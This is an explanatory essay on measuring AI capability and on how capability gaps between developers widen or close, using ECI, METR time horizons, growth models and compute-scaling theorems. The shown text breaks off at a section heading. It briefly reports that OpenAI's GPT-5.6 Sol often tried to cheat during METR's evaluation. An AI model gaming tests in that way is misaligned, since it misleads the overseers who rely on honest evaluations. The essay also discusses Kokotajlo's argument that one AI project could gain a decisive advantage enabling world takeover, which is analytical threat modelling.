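# How the spread of capability across AI systems changes over time, and what it does to bargaining and cooperation between AI agents

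## How capability is measured and what a gap between two systems means

AI agents are systems that take a series of actions towards a goal, often on behalf of a person or a firm. Some now bargain with one another, and the two sides can differ in capability, which means how well a system performs tasks. *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small market that the AI company Anthropic set up in December 2025, in which agents bought and sold employees' belongings without human help. Anthropic ran the market several times, with different models behind the agents. In one run, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, sold an employee's broken folding bike for $38. In another, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, sold the bike to the same buyer for $65.

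Haiku and Opus belong to a large and changing population of AI systems. A few developers build the most capable systems of the day. Others reach the same level months later, and many older or cheaper models stay in use because they are good enough. The spread is how far apart in capability the systems in use are at a given time. It can grow as leaders pull away or shrink as followers catch up. Nobody can observe capability directly, so the size of the spread, and even whether it is growing, depends on how one measures capability.

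### Four measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The simplest measure of a model is the percentage it gets right, so a one-point gap between two models means that one solved one more task in every hundred. This percentage is easy to read, but it separates models only in the middle of the range. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%, while a good model and an extremely good one both score 100%. (On a four-option multiple-choice test, the floor is nearer 25% because of guessing.) Models improve so fast that they don't stay in the middle of the range for long.

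The Elo rating comes from chess and replaces the marking rule with opponents. A player gains points by winning and loses them by losing, and the difference between two ratings R predicts the result of the next game:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

In the Elo rating system, a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning, 200 points means 76%, and 400 points means 91%, or odds of ten to one. Each extra point multiplies the odds of winning by the same small factor at every level of play. Some AI leaderboards apply the method to models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. A rating holds only for the game that produced it, and the same players' ratings will be closer together in a game with more luck.

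Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, carried the idea over to tests by treating each benchmark as a kind of opponent. Their method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single scale of model capability. Its core is one equation:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope α sets how sharply the score rises as C passes D. Ho and colleagues gathered 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and found the values of C, D and α that best fit them. Models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared through a chain of other models whose benchmarks overlap.

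Suppose one model scores 88% on a benchmark and another scores 27%. Rearranging the equation gives α(C − D) = ln(score/(1 − score)), which is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2, for the stronger model and ln(0.27/0.73), or about −1, for the weaker. Subtracting one from the other cancels the difficulty D, but the gap in capability still depends on the slope α. With a slope of 1, the models are about three units apart. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives slopes of 0.08 for the benchmark WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI on the scale it currently publishes. On that scale, the same two scores would put the models about 37 ECI points apart if they came from WeirdML and about 14 if they came from ARC-AGI.

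The zero and the unit of this scale are conventions. Adding the same number to every C and D leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling every C and D while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues fixed the zero and the unit by giving an old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2.65. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one ECI point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models.

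A single number also hides differences in skill. In the data of Ho and colleagues, several Claude models did better than the equation predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. Epoch AI also cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, tune their models to benchmarks more than developers of closed models do. If so, the index understates how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

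METR, a research non-profit, measures AI capability by how long tasks take people. It pays professionals to attempt software tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length, or uses an estimate where it lacks reliable timings. Each model then attempts the tasks several times, and METR fits a curve for the chance of success against task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are. People often misread it as the time an agent needs, but agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than a person would. In the examples in The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, a person takes around 45 minutes to train a simple classifier and about four hours to train an image model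 that withstands adversarial inputs.

This measure is the easiest of the four to grasp because its unit is an hour of skilled human work, but it is very noisy near the frontier. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because only five of the 228 tasks in the suite took a person 16 hours or longer. The result can also depend heavily on how cheating is scored. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often tried to cheat. Its horizon was 11.3 hours with those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reported. METR's November 2026 update added far longer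 and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These ease the shortage of hard tasks but don't settle how to score cheating.

### Why capability has no natural scale

An ordinal scale gives only order, like finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, equal steps mean equal amounts, but the zero is arbitrary. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same increase as going from 20 to 30, yet 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, like those for length and price, has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense.

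Time horizon is a ratio scale of working hours, and a benchmark percentage is a ratio scale of tasks solved, but neither is necessarily a ratio scale of capability. Someone who gets six sums right out of ten is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but hardly 50% better. *General capability*, an essay from August 2026, argues that every current measure tracks something related to capability, but that the relation could be nonlinear at any point on the scale. The measures can then support claims about which model is better, but not about how much better.

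How a spread in capability appears to change depends on the measure. For example, two models might both improve while staying 10 ECI points apart. The percentages below follow from the ECI equation and Epoch AI's published figures for ARC-AGI. The time horizons start from METR's estimate of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 and use Epoch AI's rough rule, from the launch of the index, that a 5-point rise in ECI corresponds to a doubling of the time horizon.

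| ECI of the two models | Scores on ARC-AGI | Gap in score | Time horizons | Gap in working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 and 130 | 0.5% and 3.8% | 3 points | 2.1 and 8.6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 140 and 150 | 25% and 72% | 47 points | 34 minutes and 2 h 17 min | 1 h 43 min |
| 160 and 170 | 95.5% and 99.4% | 4 points | 9 and 37 hours | 27 hours |

The gap between the two systems is constant on the index. On the benchmark, it widens and then nearly closes because scores cannot exceed 100%. In working time, which has no upper limit, the gap grows rapidly, although the ratio between the two horizons stays at four. Someone could therefore choose a column to argue either that AI systems are converging or that the leaders are pulling ahead.

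Neither the ECI column nor the hours column is clearly the right scale. Epoch AI treats the ECI as an interval scale, on which a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. According to the essay, however, the spacing comes from the S-shaped curve the modellers chose, and other curves would fit the scores about as well but space the models differently. As for hours, METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719. If hours were the true unit, that single version update would be a greater advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

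Taking logarithms of the hours removes that oddity and makes the two measures agree more closely. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line from their capability score to the logarithm of time horizon explains about 85% of the variation between models. This agreement cannot show whether the hours or their logarithm should count as capability. Equal multiples of time also don't always mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rises nearly in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, so a ratio of time horizons is a fair guide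 to a capability gap over most of the range but a poor one at the short end.

The objection rules out bare statements such as "the gap has doubled". It does not affect rank order, since stretching or squeezing a scale never changes which of two models is ahead, though a different mix of tests can. It also does not affect the lag, which is the number of months between the leader reaching a given level and the follower reaching it, because the number assigned to that level makes no difference. In the table, if both models gain ECI points at the same steady pace, the lag is identical in all three rows. The lag does not measure how much those months matter.

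Win rates and prices also hold however capability is defined, because they are outcomes and don't have to be converted into a measure of capability. The bike sold for $27 more in one run than in the other under any definition. But these results apply only to the setting they come from, so a model that usually wins at haggling over bikes may not win at drafting contracts.

### Log-normal spreads

Many positive quantities, such as incomes, cluster at modest values and have a long upper tail. The standard description of this shape is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. It suits measures such as time horizon, where ratios are meaningful. If time horizons are log-normal and the ECI rises linearly with their logarithm, the same models form a distribution with a long upper tail on time horizon and a bell curve on the ECI,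 and neither description is more correct.

A log-normal distribution needs two numbers. The median m sets its location. The log spread s, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of capability, sets how far apart the systems lie in proportion to one another. Since the 95th percentile of a normal curve lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle,

95th percentile / median = e^(1.645 s)

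When the log spread s is 0.5, a system at the 95th percentile has e^0.82, or about 2.3, times the median capability. Doubling s to 1 raises this ratio to e^1.645, or about 5.2. Because s is in the exponent, modest changes in s cause large changes in this ratio. If every system improves by the same factor, s stays the same, even though the absolute differences grow by that factor.

The ratio of top to median is often easier to picture than s, and it can be converted to a time lag if the pace of progress is known. If the median doubles every six months, a ratio of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so the median system trails the 95th percentile by roughly 7 months. A ratio of 5.2 is about 2.4 doublings, or 14 months. If the median instead doubles every three months, both lags halve while the log spread stays the same. A shrinking lag can therefore mean that followers are catching up or only that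 everyone is moving faster, and distinguishing the two requires a second measure.

### Terms from game theory

None of these measures shows how much a capability gap is worth to the agents on either side of it. Working that out requires game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. Here, a capability gap is the difference between two interacting agents, not the spread across the whole population. A payoff is a number for how much a party values an outcome. A strategy is a full plan of action. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each party, in which no party can gain by changing only its own strategy, though the outcome may still be bad for everyone.

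In the bike example, suppose the seller would have taken anything above $30 and the buyer would have paid up to $80. (These limits are invented.) If bargaining fails, the seller keeps a bike worth $30 to him and the buyer keeps her money, an outcome called the disagreement point. Any deal creates a surplus of $50 over that outcome, the difference between what the bike is worth to the buyer and to the seller. At $38, the seller gets $8 of the surplus and the buyer gets $42. At $65, the seller gets $35 and the buyer gets $15. The better agent moved $27 from one side to the other without changing the total.

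That is a conflict over shares, in which the total stays fixed and the parties want opposite things. Agents can also both lose by failing to coordinate. Two agents that must exchange files both gain if they settle on the same format, whichever it is, but if each picks a different one, the work stalls and both lose. Most real dealings involve both conflict and coordination. Each agent may prefer the format it already uses, so they agree on the need to match but disagree about who should switch. Hard bargaining can also leave both sides worse off, because if an agent holds out for $75, there may be no sale and no surplus to share.

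## How log-normal spreads arise and when they widen

How unequal two agents are when they meet depends on the spread of capability across the systems in use, which depends on how developers progress relative to one another. In simple growth models, the spread widens without limit if developers progress independently and settles at a fixed size if those behind catch up. It rises and falls with the pace of progress if followers retrace the leader's path after a delay.

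### Independent proportional growth

Suppose each developer's capability grows by a factor of either 1.5 or 3 each year, with equal odds regardless of its current level. If all developers start at 1, about half are at 1.5 and half at 3 after one year. After two years, about a quarter are at 2.25, half at 4.5 and a quarter at 9. After three years, the levels are about 3.4, 6.8, 13.5 and 27, in the approximate proportions 1 : 3 : 3 : 1. Neighbouring levels always differ by a factor of two, so they are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, with most developers near the middle. On an ordinary scale, the distribution has a long upper tail.

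The economist Robert Gibrat described growth of this kind in firms around 1930, and the rule that proportional growth does not depend on size is now known as Gibrat's law. Mitzenmacher, in *A Brief History of Generative Models for Power Law and Lognormal Distributions*, explains why it produces a log-normal distribution. If F₁, F₂ and so on are the factors by which capability X grows in successive years, then

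ln X(t) = ln X(0) + ln F₁ + ln F₂ + … + ln F_t

By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent random terms approaches a normal distribution under fairly mild conditions. The logarithm of capability is a sum of the logarithms of the yearly factors, so it approaches a normal distribution, and capability approaches a log-normal one, even if the yearly factors are distributed very differently.

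The variances of independent terms add up. Let V be the variance of log capability, which is the square of the log spread s, and let u be the standard deviation of one year's ln F across developers. Then

V(t) = V₀ + u²t

Only differences between developers count towards u, because a discovery that doubles everyone's capability doubles the median without changing the log spread. If u is 0.5 and all developers start with equal capability, the log spread is 0.5 after one year, 1 after four and 1.5 after nine. A system at the 95th percentile then has 11.8 times the median capability. The log spread s keeps growing, but more slowly each year, because it is proportional to the square root of time.

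### Catch-up

Independence is a poor description of an industry in which developers study one another's products. Catch-up adds a pull towards the average. Let x be the distance of a developer's log capability from the average. Without new shocks, x shrinks at a rate θ, so that x(t) = x(0)e^(−θt). New shocks of size u keep arriving, as before. The variance then changes according to

dV/dt = u² − 2θV

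Shocks add u² each year, and catch-up removes 2θV. (The 2 appears because the square of a gap shrinks twice as fast as the gap.) The two effects balance when

V = u²/2θ

With u = 0.5 and θ = 1 per year, the variance settles at 0.125 and the log spread at about 0.35, which puts the 95th percentile at 1.8 times the median. Half of any gap closes in ln 2/θ, or about eight months. The settled log spread is u/√(2θ), so halving the shock size u halves the spread, while doubling the catch-up rate θ cuts it by only 29%.

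The spread moves toward this level from above or below. With the same numbers, a log spread of 1 falls to 0.49 within a year, but a log spread of 0.1 rises to 0.33. Laggards can therefore be catching up while the spread widens. Young, Higgins and Levy (2008), in *Sigma Convergence versus Beta Convergence*, found this in the incomes of 3,058 American counties between 1970 and 1998. Other things being equal, poorer counties grew faster, closing about 2% or 7% of their gap each year depending on the estimation method, but the standard deviation of log income rose from 0.273 to 0.289.

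Young and colleagues also point out that catch-up can widen the spread when members of a population are heading for different levels. If two economies have equal incomes today, but one is far below its long-run level and the other has reached its own, the first will pull ahead. Similarly, an AI developer with a tenth of the leader's budget may quickly reach the level that budget supports and then stop gaining.

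There is some direct evidence of catch-up in AI. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) reports that developers catch up more in the categories where they are further behind the leader. Chance could explain part of this, because a developer with an unluckily low score in one round will tend to do better in the next. The overall spread can also grow despite this kind of catch-up, as the counties show.

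### Followers on a delay

Suppose instead that every follower reaches each of the leader's levels after a lag ℓ. If log capability grows at a steady rate g, which means that capability doubles every d = ln 2/g, then

leader's capability / follower's capability = e^(gℓ) = 2^(ℓ/d)

When capability doubles every four months, a four-month lag is a factor of 2. When it doubles every two months, the same lag is a factor of 4. Across a whole population,

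log spread = g × standard deviation of the lags

so lags with a standard deviation of four months give a log spread of 0.69 at the slower pace and 1.39 at the faster one. The distribution is log-normal only if the lags follow a bell curve.

A doubling every four months is close to the recent pace. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites METR's estimates that the time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 196 days over 2019–2025. A four-month lag corresponds to a 1.9-fold difference in time horizon at the first rate and a 1.5-fold difference at the second.

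The pace of progress also changes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures. The trend was roughly two to three times as steep for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, as for other models. If lags stayed the same, an acceleration of that size would turn a capability ratio of 2 between leader and follower into a ratio of 4 to 8. The ratio would climb over the length of one lag, until followers reached the point where the leader had sped up. Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth measure, built from the WeirdML benchmark, so the same lags would leave ratios on that measure unchanged.

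### Absolute gaps, ratios and lags

Someone who says that the leaders are pulling ahead may mean that absolute gaps are widening, that ratios are widening or that lags are lengthening. These can move in different directions. Take a leader with a time horizon of 8 hours and a follower with one of 4 hours, at a time when horizons double every four months. The follower is 4 hours, a factor of 2 and four months behind. A year later, the pair could stand in any of these positions:

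| What happens during the year | Leader | Follower | Absolute gap | Ratio | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizons still double every 4 months, same lag | 64 h | 32 h | 32 h | 2 | 4 months |
| Horizons double every 2 months, same lag | 512 h | 128 h | 384 h | 4 | 4 months |
| Horizons double every 2 months, shorter lag | 512 h | 181 h | 331 h | 2.8 | 3 months |
| Horizons double every 2 months, same ratio | 512 h | 256 h | 256 h | 2 | 2 months |
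| Horizons double every 8 months, same ratio | 22.6 h | 11.3 h | 11.3 h | 2 | 8 months |

The absolute gap grows in every case because both horizons grow. It also grows across whole populations. With a constant log spread of 0.5, the 95th percentile exceeds the median by 1.3 hours when the median is 1 hour and by about 10 hours when the median is 8 hours. When the lag falls to three months, the follower is less far behind in time than it was at the start, but the leader's horizon is a larger multiple of the follower's.

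Percentage scores are the exception, as *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes, since their upper limit eventually closes even the absolute gap.

### What changes the parameters

Copying raises θ and shortens lags. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) compares it to the rapid growth of Japan and China in the twentieth century, when they adopted technologies already developed elsewhere. In AI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on training techniques from American companies. Even announcing a model can help others copy it. When OpenAI presented o1, it published a graph of performance against the amount of computing the model used while answering, which Forethought thinks made similar systems much easier to reproduce.

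A follower can also train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. Rivals can start only once the developer sells access to the stronger model, so holding it back for six months delays distillation by six months. Staff who change employers take know-how with them, and spies and hackers can steal what those staff don't take.

Secrecy widens the spread of capability. Forethought tentatively concludes that a country leading in AI could outgrow all others economically, but only with a concerted effort to stop the technology from spreading. Its government would have to block profitable foreign sales that its own companies were competing to make. Secrecy may become easier, though. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that leaks and spying would fall steeply once AI systems had replaced the people who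 hold sensitive knowledge.

The size of the shocks, u, depends on how much luck varies between developers. It would probably be larger if each developer spent a year's budget on one training run, which can fail, and smaller if they all used the same chips and published methods and released small improvements often.

AI that speeds up its maker's own research could overturn the catch-up model altogether. The most capable developer would then grow fastest, which amounts to a negative θ, and gaps in log capability would feed on themselves. Forethought illustrates such growth, for national economies, with the equation

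Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

in which the growth rate rises in proportion to output Y. Let k be 0.1 per year and let two economies start at 2 and 1. The ratio between them is 3 after two and a half years and 6 after four. (In year five, the formula makes the leader's output infinite, so it must fail before then.) But the lag is five years throughout, because the smaller economy is travelling the same path. Self-accelerating growth widens ratios without lengthening lags, unless the leader also finds ways to hold its rivals back.

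### Kokotajlo's argument about gradual takeoff

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argued that a modest lead in time could become overwhelming even if AI progress is gradual. Kokotajlo used "soft takeoff" to mean a transition like the Industrial Revolution, with many competing projects, but 10 to 100 times as fast. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to take over the world, whether or not it tries.

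He thought that several times in the past 300 years, one state could have defeated the entire world as it was 30 years earlier. By 1860, for example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete. If progress runs 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years should give the same advantage as a 30-year lead did then. The delay model gives the same result, since multiplying g by ten and dividing ℓ by ten leaves the ratio between leader and follower unchanged.

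Leads of that length already occur in technology, and Kokotajlo thought an AI project could keep one for several years. It could stay ahead of each rival without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, because it would use everything others published while keeping its own discoveries secret. Leaks and spying would not speed up tenfold, because they depend on people and institutions. Investors and parent companies already fund AI projects for years without a profit. He thought a soft takeoff had at least a 30% chance of giving a single project a decisive advantage.

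Critics replied that a project that hoards its technology gives up revenue it could reinvest. In an economy growing that fast, a backer who could afford a secretive project one year might be unable to afford it the next. Rivals could also pool their research. Kokotajlo expected such coalitions to be hard to form, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face, and he noted that a successful coalition would itself be a project with a decisive lead.

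He later found a more serious flaw himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), he explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a project has 30 ideas that its rivals lack. If the rivals gain ten ideas a year, the project is three years ahead. If they gain a hundred a year, the same 30 ideas put it less than four months ahead.

He pictured two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. This represents projects that each rely on their own discoveries. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research instead, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, so the distance grows only slightly and the gap in time shrinks dramatically. Keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year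 lead to 30 years during the twentieth century.

This correction weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. In his review, Kokotajlo still held that a decisive advantage was likely if one company did about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He also conceded to a commenter that a project's power to win might come from its lead in ideas rather than its lead in time.

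How faster progress affects the ratio of the leader's capability to a follower's depends on why the follower lags. If copying takes a fixed time, for instance because a data centre takes a year to build, faster progress widens the ratio without changing the lag. If followers lack a fixed amount of secret knowledge, faster progress shortens the lag and the ratio doesn't change. Both causes probably operate at once, so faster progress would tend to shorten lags and widen ratios.

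### Whether AI capability is log-normal

Nobody appears to have tested whether the capability of AI systems follows a log-normal distribution. A test would need a scale on which ratios are meaningful, which rules out the ECI. Time horizons would work better, but METR mostly measures models near the frontier, so its data would show little about the rest. The tester would also have to decide whether to count each model once or weight it by use, since an agent is more likely to meet a popular system.

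The log-normal shape is therefore only an assumption, and some of the results above do not need it. The equations for V hold for any distribution with a finite variance, and the ratio between a leader and a follower depends only on the lag and the pace. But converting a log spread into a percentile requires assuming a particular shape, and so does estimating how far the best system is ahead of the second best.

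The nearest evidence concerns training compute, the number of calculations that go into training a model. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, examined 296 notable models from 2017 to 2023 and judged it unclear which standard distribution, if any, fits. They found a regularity in spending instead. If m is a model's compute as a fraction of that year's largest, the share of all training compute that goes to models of size m or smaller is roughly

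A(m) = m^k, with k between 0.9 and 1.1

When k is 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest account for 90% of the compute, and models in the next tenfold band down account for 9%. A typical model in the upper band uses ten times as much compute as one in the lower band, so both bands contain the same number of models. The distribution of models is therefore flat on a logarithmic scale up to the largest model, whereas a log-normal distribution would have a hump.

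The actual counts near the top fit this only in some years. In 2023, 5 models were within a factor of about three of the largest, 6 were in the next threefold band down, and 6 were in the band below that. In 2021, the counts were 4, 15 and 8, which looks more like a hump. These counts are too small to be conclusive, and the database is weighted towards models that were costly, popular, highly cited or record-breaking, so it misses many small ones.

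Compute is only one input to capability. If capability rose as a fixed power of compute, a flat distribution of log compute would give a flat distribution of log capability, only narrower or wider. But Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) that returns to compute diminish, which would bring the most capable systems closer together. Models with the same compute can also differ in capability because their training methods and data differ.

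The best-known alternative to the log-normal is a power law, in which the share of systems above a level x falls in proportion to x^(−a). Mitzenmacher shows that small changes to Gibrat's process can produce a power law. In one example, based on a 1950s theory of incomes, a person's income doubles with probability 1/3 and halves with probability 2/3 but cannot fall below a minimum. The share of people with more than x eventually settles at the minimum divided by x. A good open-weight model could set a similar minimum in AI, because nobody would need to use anything worse. Mixing systems that have been through different numbers of growth steps can also produce a power-law tail, and the AI systems in use at any time include old and new ones.

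Log-normal and power-law distributions are hard to tell apart except at the extreme. For example, if a log-normal with a log spread of 0.5 and a power-law tail have the same median and 95th percentile, the best system in a thousand has 4.7 times the median capability under the log-normal and 9.2 times under the power law. As more systems join, the expected logarithm of the ratio between the best and second-best systems slowly shrinks under a log-normal but stays at 1/a under a power law with tail exponent a. Because there are only a few leading developers to observe, data on today's systems could fit both curves and leave the size of the leader's advantage uncertain.

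The leading systems might instead be nearly equal, with a long tail of older and cheaper ones below them. The delay model tends to produce this pattern when several developers follow the leader closely, since no lag can be less than zero. A log-normal curve would fit this pattern badly, because the long lower tail would inflate the log spread and the curve would predict a clear leader where there was none. Two agents built on frontier models would usually be well matched. Large capability gaps would arise mainly when one side used an older or cheaper model, as the seller with the $38 bike did.

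## Whether spending more on computing keeps a leader ahead

How fast a developer progresses depends partly on what it spends on compute, the calculations that train and run its models. Gundlach and colleagues predicted in 2025 that models trained on small budgets, which they called "meek", would come close to the best. They argued that a developer whose budget grows every year would not pull away from one whose budget stays fixed, because extra compute brings diminishing returns while better hardware and algorithms help everyone.

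### A growing budget against a fixed one

Their argument concerns loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts the next piece of a text. Loss falls as compute C rises:

L(C) = A·C^(−α) + L₀

L₀ is the lowest loss any model can reach, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α is about 0.155, so halving the part of the loss above L₀ takes about 90 times the compute.

Suppose two developers each start with $1,000 of compute, C₀. Hardware gets 1.4 times better for the money each year (g_h), and better algorithms make each calculation go 2.8 times as far (g_a). Both developers enjoy these gains, but only the leader also multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year (g_i). After t years, the difference in loss is

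ΔL = A[(g_a g_h)^t C₀]^(−α) − A[(g_i g_a g_h)^t C₀]^(−α)

The follower's effective compute, which counts the gains from algorithms, grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold. With the paper's values, both start with a loss 0.85 above the floor. The gap between them peaks at 0.20 after 3.3 years, when the follower is 0.42 above the floor and the leader 0.22. After ten years, the leader spends over 300,000 times as much as the follower, but the gap is down to 0.09. After 20 years it is 0.01. The gap opens because the leader's loss falls faster at first, then closes as the follower keeps improving and the leader has almost nothing left to gain.

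The peak comes at

t = ln[ln(g_i g_a g_h) / ln(g_a g_h)] / (α ln g_i)

The exponent α matters a great deal here. An older estimate of 0.057 moves the peak from about three years to nine or ten.

However, the follower falls further and further behind when the lag is measured in years. With these growth rates, it takes ten years to reach the effective compute the leader had after about five. The gap in loss closes only because later years of progress reduce loss by less than earlier ones.

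Loss is also an incomplete guide to what a model can do. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives some of his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had nearly the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the ECI. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of them, 0.876, but scored only 137.

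Gundlach and colleagues expected models to converge because they were all approaching the same target, the patterns in human text. They were unsure whether this would hold for models that learn from their own synthetic data or from data chosen during training.

### Meek and mighty measures

The same three researchers revised the argument in 2026 with Alex Fogelson and Zachary Brown. Their paper, *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, shows that the same growth in compute can close the gap on one measure and leave it open on another.

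Let P(C) be a model's performance when its developer uses effective compute C. P must be smooth and must never fall as C rises. The leader's compute grows as b^t C₀ and the follower's as a^t C₀, with b > a > 1. The measure P is meek if, for all such a, b and C₀,

lim (t→∞) [P(b^t C₀) − P(a^t C₀)] = 0

and mighty if the gap does not vanish. On a mighty measure, the gap may grow forever or settle at a constant.

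One theorem covers measures with an upper bound:

If P(C) ≤ M for all C, then P is meek.

Performance that keeps rising with compute but cannot pass a ceiling must approach some highest level. Both developers' compute grows without limit, so both approach that same level and the gap in their performance approaches zero.

The other theorem covers measures with no upper bound. It requires P to be well behaved, in the sense that its slope against log log C eventually only rises or only falls. Then

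P is meek if and only if lim (C→∞) P(C) / log log C = 0

An unbounded measure is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The logarithms of the two developers' compute are t log b + log C₀ and t log a + log C₀. Their difference grows forever, but their ratio approaches log b / log a. Taking the logarithm again turns that ratio into a difference, which approaches log(log b / log a). The gap between the developers therefore never closes if the measure is log log C, but it shrinks to zero if the measure grows more slowly than that.

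Very little grows more slowly than log log C, where C is compute. Squaring C from 10^20 to 10^40 operations raises log log C only from 3.8 to 4.5, so almost any unbounded measure in practical use will be mighty. The division between meek and mighty measures stays the same if compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, though gaps then take longer to close.

### Accuracy, error rates and time horizons

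The paper applies the idea to METR's time horizons, starting both developers at the level of GPT-4 in March 2023. The leader's horizon doubles every seven months. The follower travels the same path at 55% of the speed, which follows from slightly different growth rates: 1.36 for hardware, 2.8 for algorithms and 3 for the leader's spending. METR's curve for success against task length then gives each developer's chance of completing a one-hour task. Working the calculation through gives these results:

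| Years after an equal start | Success on a one-hour task, follower and leader | Gap in success | Follower's failures per failure by the leader | Time horizons, follower and leader | Ratio of horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% and 51% | 22 points | 1.4 | 22 and 64 minutes | 2.9 |
| 4 | 56% and 89% | 33 points | 4 | 1.3 and 11 hours | 8.5 |
| 8 | 92.4% and 99.8% | 7 points | 37 | 18 and 1,300 hours | 73 |
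| 12 | 99.1% and 99.997% | 0.9 points | 250 | 250 and 154,000 hours | 620 |

These illustrate the theorems and are not forecasts. Horizons have recently doubled faster than every seven months, and nobody knows whether the trend will continue for tasks that would take a person decades.

Accuracy on a fixed test cannot exceed 100%, so a leader's advantage on it eventually shrinks. The gap peaks at about 34 percentage points after three and a half years and has almost closed after twelve.

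The logarithm of the error rate has no such limit. Engineers sometimes count reliability in nines, so that 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. After twelve years the leader is more than two nines ahead, although the two accuracies look nearly identical. A separate derivation in the paper, from the scaling law for loss, also favors the leader when reliability is counted in nines, but the gains come more slowly because each halving of the error rate takes about 90 times the compute. Extra nines matter most in long jobs. If every one of 20 steps must succeed, an agent that is 97% reliable at each step finishes 54% of jobs, while one that is 99.9% reliable finishes 98%.

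Time horizon is mighty too, and the ratio between the two developers grows along with the absolute gap.

The paper describes two hypothetical software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be right as often as possible between checks. The other wants to hand over the longest task that the agent can finish at a tolerable error rate. The first engineer will have less and less reason to pay for the leader's model, because the cheaper one is nearly always right as well. For the engineer who delegates long tasks, the leader's advantage will grow every year. The two agents are the same in both cases, so which AI developer is ahead depends on the job.

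Spending more on computing can keep giving a leader an advantage over other AI agents after it has stopped helping against people. In board games such as Hex and Connect Four, Elo ratings have risen roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute, so a leader that keeps increasing its compute faster than a follower can keep widening the ratings gap. The chance of beating a fixed opponent levels off, since it cannot exceed 100%. A cheap phone can already defeat the world chess champion, so a stronger engine has no further advantage against people, but it can still have a large one against the phone. Suppose each tenfold rise in compute is worth 200 Elo points (an invented figure), and two developers start with equal spending. If the leader triples its spending each year and the follower's stays flat, the leader would beat the follower 63% of the time after one year and 94% after five.

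A contest with a single prize favours the leader even when performance has an upper limit, because a tiny margin can decide the winner. This advantage may end in games that have a perfect strategy, since ratings level off as players approach perfect play. Gundlach and colleagues saw less reason to expect convergence in open-ended competition, where an agent can look for situations its opponent has never faced.

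### Compute at run time

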